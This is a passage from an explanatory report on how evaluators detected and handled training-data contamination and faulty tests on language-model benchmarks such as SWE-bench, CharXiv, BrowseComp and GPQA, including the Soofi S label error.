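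If contamination explains the small models' lead, the lead should also be concentrated on items they had seen and should largely disappear on new items of matched difficulty. A few copies of each item in the training data might be enough for the models to memorise answers to the 102 yes-or-no and multiple-choice items, but they would probably need many more to recite solutions to the 13 GSM8K items.

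## How have evaluators handled suspected contamination in practice?

SWE-bench Verified is a well-documented case in which evaluators had to decide whether a benchmark's scores were still meaningful. It has 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. In each task, a model gets a bug report or feature request, along with the code from before the developers' fix, and must write its own change. Hidden tests from the developers' fix check whether that change is correct. In the six months before February 2026, the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. OpenAI investigated whether the remaining failures were caused by the models' limitations or by problems with the benchmark.

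### Faulty tests as a second explanation

OpenAI took 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six software engineers reviewed each one. The reviewers found serious faults in 82 tasks (59.4%). In 49, the tests required details that the task never mentioned. For example, one set of tests required a function named `get_annotation`, so a correct solution that used another name would fail. In another 26, the tests checked functionality that the task did not describe. One of these tasks described a single bug, but its tests also checked the fixes for two others.

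A model that solved every other task but none of these 82 would score 83.6%, so the faults could explain why scores levelled off near 80%. They also make some successes suspicious, because a model that passes a test for an unstated name may have known the name already. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, worth 6.2 points in total. The tests for one of them required a new parameter, `edit_only`, in the web framework Django. The task description didn't explicitly ask for it, but GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned that Django might have added such a parameter around version 4.1. The model could have learned this from Django's release notes without ever seeing the benchmark, but the effect on its score would be the same.

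### What three models could reproduce

To look for recall more directly, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task. This was a more flexible form of completion test. GPT-5 knew each task's ID, description, reference fix and tests. It had 15 turns in which to try different approaches, and it could write the start of the other model's reply. After each turn, a judge model rated how much new information about the task had appeared, from "none" to "strong". A second judge checked that GPT-5 had not given too much away in the strong cases, and OpenAI's staff reviewed the examples they published:

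| Model | What GPT-5 supplied | What the model produced |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Task ID and part of a sentence from the description | The class and method to change, and the new condition `if username is None or password is None` |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Task ID and a summary of the issue | The file and method, four lines of code and the exact comment above them |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Task ID | Details of the description, and the old and new rules for valid usernames |

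Gemini's answer is the most convincing evidence of memorisation, because the ID gave no hint of what the task was about. GPT-5.2 could have worked out the username check from its hint, but the password check is harder to guess. Claude quoted lines that the fix deleted, so they were already in the project's public code. This shows that Claude had memorised the old code, but is weaker evidence that the model had memorised the fix.

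OpenAI concluded that all three models had seen at least some of the tasks and solutions in training. It did not report how many of the 500 tasks produced strong evidence, or what the same questioning would produce on tasks too new to be in the training data, so the analysis can't show how many points memorisation added to any model's score. OpenAI stopped reporting the scores, without trying to correct them, and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. Its questioning there had found fewer and milder cases of contamination, and no model had produced a complete fix.

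### The replacement had faults too

OpenAI later withdrew that recommendation. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro as possibly broken. A researcher working with AI agents confirmed 200 of these (27.4% of all public tasks), while software engineers, with five reviewing each task, put the number at 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

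Some of these faults raise scores instead of lowering them. In 9.4% of all tasks, the engineers' most common choice for the main problem was weak tests, which let incomplete fixes pass. The best score on the benchmark had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of tasks are broken, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some of those passes could be due to weak tests, and others to good guesses or memorised details.

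Faulty items are therefore an alternative explanation for surprisingly high scores as well as low ones. They are also likely to be common in any set of items chosen because strong models fail them, such as OpenAI's 138 tasks and Hakim's 115 inverse items.

### Rescoring without the suspect items

About six weeks after OpenAI's analysis, Claude Mythos Preview passed the apparent ceiling of 83.6%. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model reports a score of 93.9% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 80.8% for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. To reach that score, Mythos Preview must have solved at least 51 of OpenAI's 82 faulty tasks on average. It may have memorised what the hidden tests required or inferred it from the surrounding code, or some of the tasks may have been easier to solve than the reviewers thought.

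Anthropic screened for memorisation by having a Claude model compare every solution with the reference fix and estimate the probability that the solution was memorised. The model counted copied code as evidence if the problem could have been solved another way, and it also counted distinctive comments that matched the original. Anthropic told it to ignore similarities that any competent programmer would produce, which addresses the main weakness of diversity checks. A separate program searched for copied comments.

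If either check flagged any attempt by any of the models compared, Anthropic treated the task as suspect for all of them. It then recalculated the scores at every possible threshold for the estimated probability. At its reference threshold of 0.7, this removed 8% to 15% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro and a multilingual version. Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6 shrank by at most 3.5 points:

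| Benchmark | Lead on all tasks | Smallest possible lead after removal |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 13.1 points | 9.6 points |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 9.5 points | 6.0 points |
| SWE-bench Pro | 24.4 points | 20.9 points |

Anthropic concluded that memorisation does not explain the improvement, and noted similar gains on its private benchmarks. But it also found signs of some memorisation. When it put the suspect tasks back, the older models' scores fell while Mythos Preview's stayed about the same. This could be because Mythos Preview had memorised solutions to some hard tasks that the older models could not solve, or because it was more capable. In one case, Mythos Preview worked out and tested its own solution, then finished with helper functions identical to those in the reference fix.

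The system card reports no test of the screen on solutions known to be memorised, so its miss rate is unknown. It could easily miss a model that has memorised one crucial detail, such as the name `edit_only`, and writes the rest of the code itself. Comparing the tasks Anthropic's screen flagged with OpenAI's 82 faulty tasks would show whether Mythos Preview's successes on the faulty tasks look copied.

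### When the developer can search the training data

Anthropic could also search its own training data, which contained the text of most questions and answers from CharXiv Reasoning, a test of understanding charts from scientific papers. To estimate the effect of this contamination, Anthropic altered 100 items by hand so that the correct answer changed; a question about the second-highest line on a chart, for example, might become one about the second-lowest. Mythos Preview, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro all scored higher on the altered items than on the originals.

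Anthropic took this as evidence that memorisation contributed little. However, all three models improved, which suggests that the altered items may have been easier, and this could have hidden a benefit from memorisation. A model that had certainly not seen CharXiv would have been a better baseline. For MMMU-Pro, a test with images from sources such as textbooks and exams, Anthropic found many of the images in its training data. Too few of the questions were easy to alter, so Anthropic left the benchmark out of the system card.

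Anthropic used response length to check for memorisation on BrowseComp, a benchmark that asks models to find obscure facts on the web. Mythos Preview scored 86.9% with web access and 24.0% without web access or a separate reasoning stage. Some of the responses without web access were more than 5,000 tokens long and reached the answer by deduction. Among shorter responses, 15.1% were correct, which Anthropic considers a better upper bound on memorisation than 24.0%.

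This uses length more directly than Hakim does, because it separates one model's responses by how the model seems to have reached the answer. But 15.1% is not a strict upper bound, since a model can remember an answer and still write a long derivation. The figure could also be too high, because the model may know some of the facts from ordinary sources.

Even if Mythos Preview had memorised 15.1% of the answers, it would have had to find about 84.6% of the others on the web to score 86.9% overall. If it could have found the memorised answers at the same rate, memorisation would have added only about 2.3 points (0.151 × 15.4). Anthropic left the score unchanged and added a warning.

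Anthropic changed the BrowseComp scores of two earlier models, which had reached some answers in unintended ways during the test. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 4.6 marks nine such answers as wrong, which lowered the score from 74.72% to 74.01%. For a multi-agent version of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic instead blocked the leaked sources and reran the 11 affected questions. The model again answered eight of them correctly, so marking every suspect answer as wrong can lower a score too much.

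### Reworded test questions in Soofi S

In July 2026, a German research consortium released Soofi S, an open German and English model with 31.6 billion parameters, along with much of its training data. People outside the consortium soon found that the data contained reworded questions from GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. These questions included some from GPQA Diamond, a 198-question subset, in both English and machine-translated German.

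The cause was a misleading label. Droste, Fitzek and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* that the developers had meant to include reworded practice questions from 25 benchmarks in the later part of pretraining. Their program selected questions labelled "train". GPQA has no practice questions, but its test questions carry that label by default. The developers confirmed the error and found similar ones for three other benchmarks, none of which they had used to evaluate the model.

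The scores had not clearly indicated a problem. During this stage of training, accuracy on GPQA Diamond rose gradually from 32.3% to 43.4%. This 11.1-point gain did not stand out, because scores also rose by 18.3 points on HumanEval and 9.0 on MMLU-STEM. The full set of practice questions made up only about 0.05% of the data for this stage.

Comparing Soofi S with a similar model gave a slightly stronger hint of contamination. According to The Decoder's *German AI consortium releases Soofi S, an open 30B model*, Soofi S originally scored 9.6 points higher on GPQA Diamond than Nemotron 3 Nano, which has the same architecture. It led by only 1.1 points on MMLU-STEM and trailed by 0.2 points on MMLU-Pro. But GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, so a 9.6-point gap is only about two standard errors and could have been partly luck.

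If the true lead on GPQA Diamond was also about one point, contamination added eight or nine points. This is a rough guess, and the developers did not measure the effect. They could have measured it by repeating the later training without the leaked questions, or by comparing the two models on new science questions of similar difficulty.

Instead, they removed GPQA from the results and recalculated the averages for all 16 models. They also withdrew a group of held-out tests that had included it. The rankings reported elsewhere did not change. The Decoder adds that Ellamind, a member of the consortium, confirmed the results with test data it had kept private.

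To prevent a repeat, the developers now check each dataset against a list of approved parts instead of relying on labels. They also search the training data for word sequences that appear in their tests. The list addresses the cause of the error, but the search might have missed the leaked questions because they were reworded. Spiesberger and colleagues found that standard filters miss most such duplicates.

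Droste and colleagues also describe unusually low scores caused by a fault in the test program, not by memorisation. Soofi S scored 9.8% on a set of 500 mathematics problems, and Nemotron scored 5.6%. The program ended each response at the first blank line or after 1,024 tokens, often before the model had given an answer. When it no longer stopped at blank lines and the limit was raised to 4,096 tokens, the scores rose to 79.4% and 64.0%. The fault had lowered the strongest models' scores most because they wrote long solutions, so it could have made weaker models appear better.

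### Changing the task when the training data are secret

Researchers who want to compare training methods may not need to settle whether a model has memorised a benchmark. They can change the task so that memorised answers are wrong. Senatorov, Vafin and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Chain-of-Thought*, first used CoDeC to check how familiar five datasets were to several small models. Pythia-1.4B served as a clean reference, because its training data are older than GSM8K and MATH:

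| Model | CoDeC score, GSM8K | CoDeC score, MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B (reference) | 1.3% | 14.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 28.2% | 45.9% |
| Falcon3-3B | 78.1% | 70.8% |

They then gave the arithmetic signs in each GSM8K problem new meanings, which they stated in the prompt. For example, "a + b" might mean 2a + 3b. The reasoning steps stayed the same, but the original answer was no longer correct. Every model had a CoDeC score of 0% on the new version.

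Senatorov and colleagues left MATH unchanged and concluded that models could solve much of it by recall, but the CoDeC scores don't establish this. All are below CoDeC's 80% warning level, and even a higher score could reflect familiarity with similar material. The changed version of GSM8K avoids the problem but also tests whether a model can follow unfamiliar rules, so its scores aren't comparable with ordinary GSM8K scores.

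### Do private benchmarks stay useful for longer?

If leaked questions were the main reason that models reach similar, high scores on old benchmarks, private benchmarks should last longer. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, tested this on 60 benchmarks. They call a benchmark saturated when it can no longer reliably separate the best models and those models are close to the highest score that seems achievable. Their index compares the best score, s₁, with the fifth best, s₅:

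R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

Saturation index = exp(−R²)

SE is the standard error of the difference between the two scores. The index is 1 if the scores are equal and approaches 0 as the gap grows. Akhtar and colleagues classed 29 of the 60 benchmarks as highly saturated, with an index of at least 0.7. They found no meaningful difference between the 56 public benchmarks and the four private ones.

Four private benchmarks are too few to rule out a large difference between public and private saturation rates. If half of public benchmarks were saturated but only a quarter of private ones, a random sample of four private benchmarks would still include at least two saturated ones about 26% of the time. The study compared benchmarks at one point in time, so it did not directly measure how quickly each became saturated.

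The index depends on a debatable choice. To keep very large benchmarks from dominating, Akhtar and colleagues replaced the number of questions, n, with its square root when calculating SE. For a benchmark of 10,000 questions on which the best model scores 95% and the fifth best 93%, the adjusted index is 0.70, which counts as high saturation. With the actual number of questions, SE is a tenth as large and the index is almost 0, which means the benchmark clearly separates the models. When they used the actual numbers, the order of the benchmarks stayed similar, but only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category out of five.

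Older benchmarks and those with fewer questions tended to be more saturated. The link with the number of questions is partly a result of how the index is calculated, because fewer questions mean a larger standard error. The trend with age was modest and not statistically significant on its own. Of benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old.

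The study still gives a reason not to treat similar high scores as a sign of contamination. Five models that can do a task would have the same saturation index as five that have memorised its answers. For example, Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* page lists the top three scores on 1 September 2026 as 95.45%, 95.20% and 94.70%, and the company no longer tests new models on the benchmark. The questions are public and have leaked into at least one model's training data, but the scores alone can't show whether the leading models had memorised the answers or could work them out.

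### Which evidence settled each case?

The evaluators had very different access to the models and their training data, and some checked more alternatives to memorisation than others:

| Case | Access | Most important evidence | Other explanations checked | What happened to the scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three models on SWE-bench Verified | Text output, and some of GPT-5.2's reasoning | Models reproduced details of tasks and fixes | Faulty tests | OpenAI stopped reporting them |
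| Mythos Preview on SWE-bench | Everything | Its lead remained without suspect tasks | Similarities any good solution would share | Recalculated at every threshold, but headline scores kept |
| Mythos Preview on CharXiv | Everything | No drop on altered items | Difficulty, by judgement only | Kept |
| Mythos Preview on BrowseComp | Everything | Few short answers were correct without web access | Deduction in long responses | Kept with a warning |
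| Soofi S on GPQA | Public training data | Outsiders found the reworded questions | None for the GPQA gain | GPQA removed and averages recalculated |
| Small models on GSM8K | Token probabilities | Higher CoDeC scores than a clean reference model | None | Task changed |

Finding GPQA questions in the training data proved that Soofi S was contaminated but did not show how much they had added to the model's apparent ability. Removing suspect tasks gave better evidence about Mythos Preview's lead, even though Anthropic could not establish exactly which solutions the model had memorised.

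None of these evaluators reported testing whether a model's repeated responses to the same item were unusually alike. Anthropic could have run this test on SWE-bench, because its scores average five attempts at each task. Its screen compared each attempt with the reference fix, which gives better evidence of copying that fix than comparing the attempts with one another would. But the screen could miss a different solution memorised from elsewhere, such as a discussion of the bug. Comparing the five attempts might reveal this, provided that Anthropic made the same comparison on new tasks with similarly short fixes.
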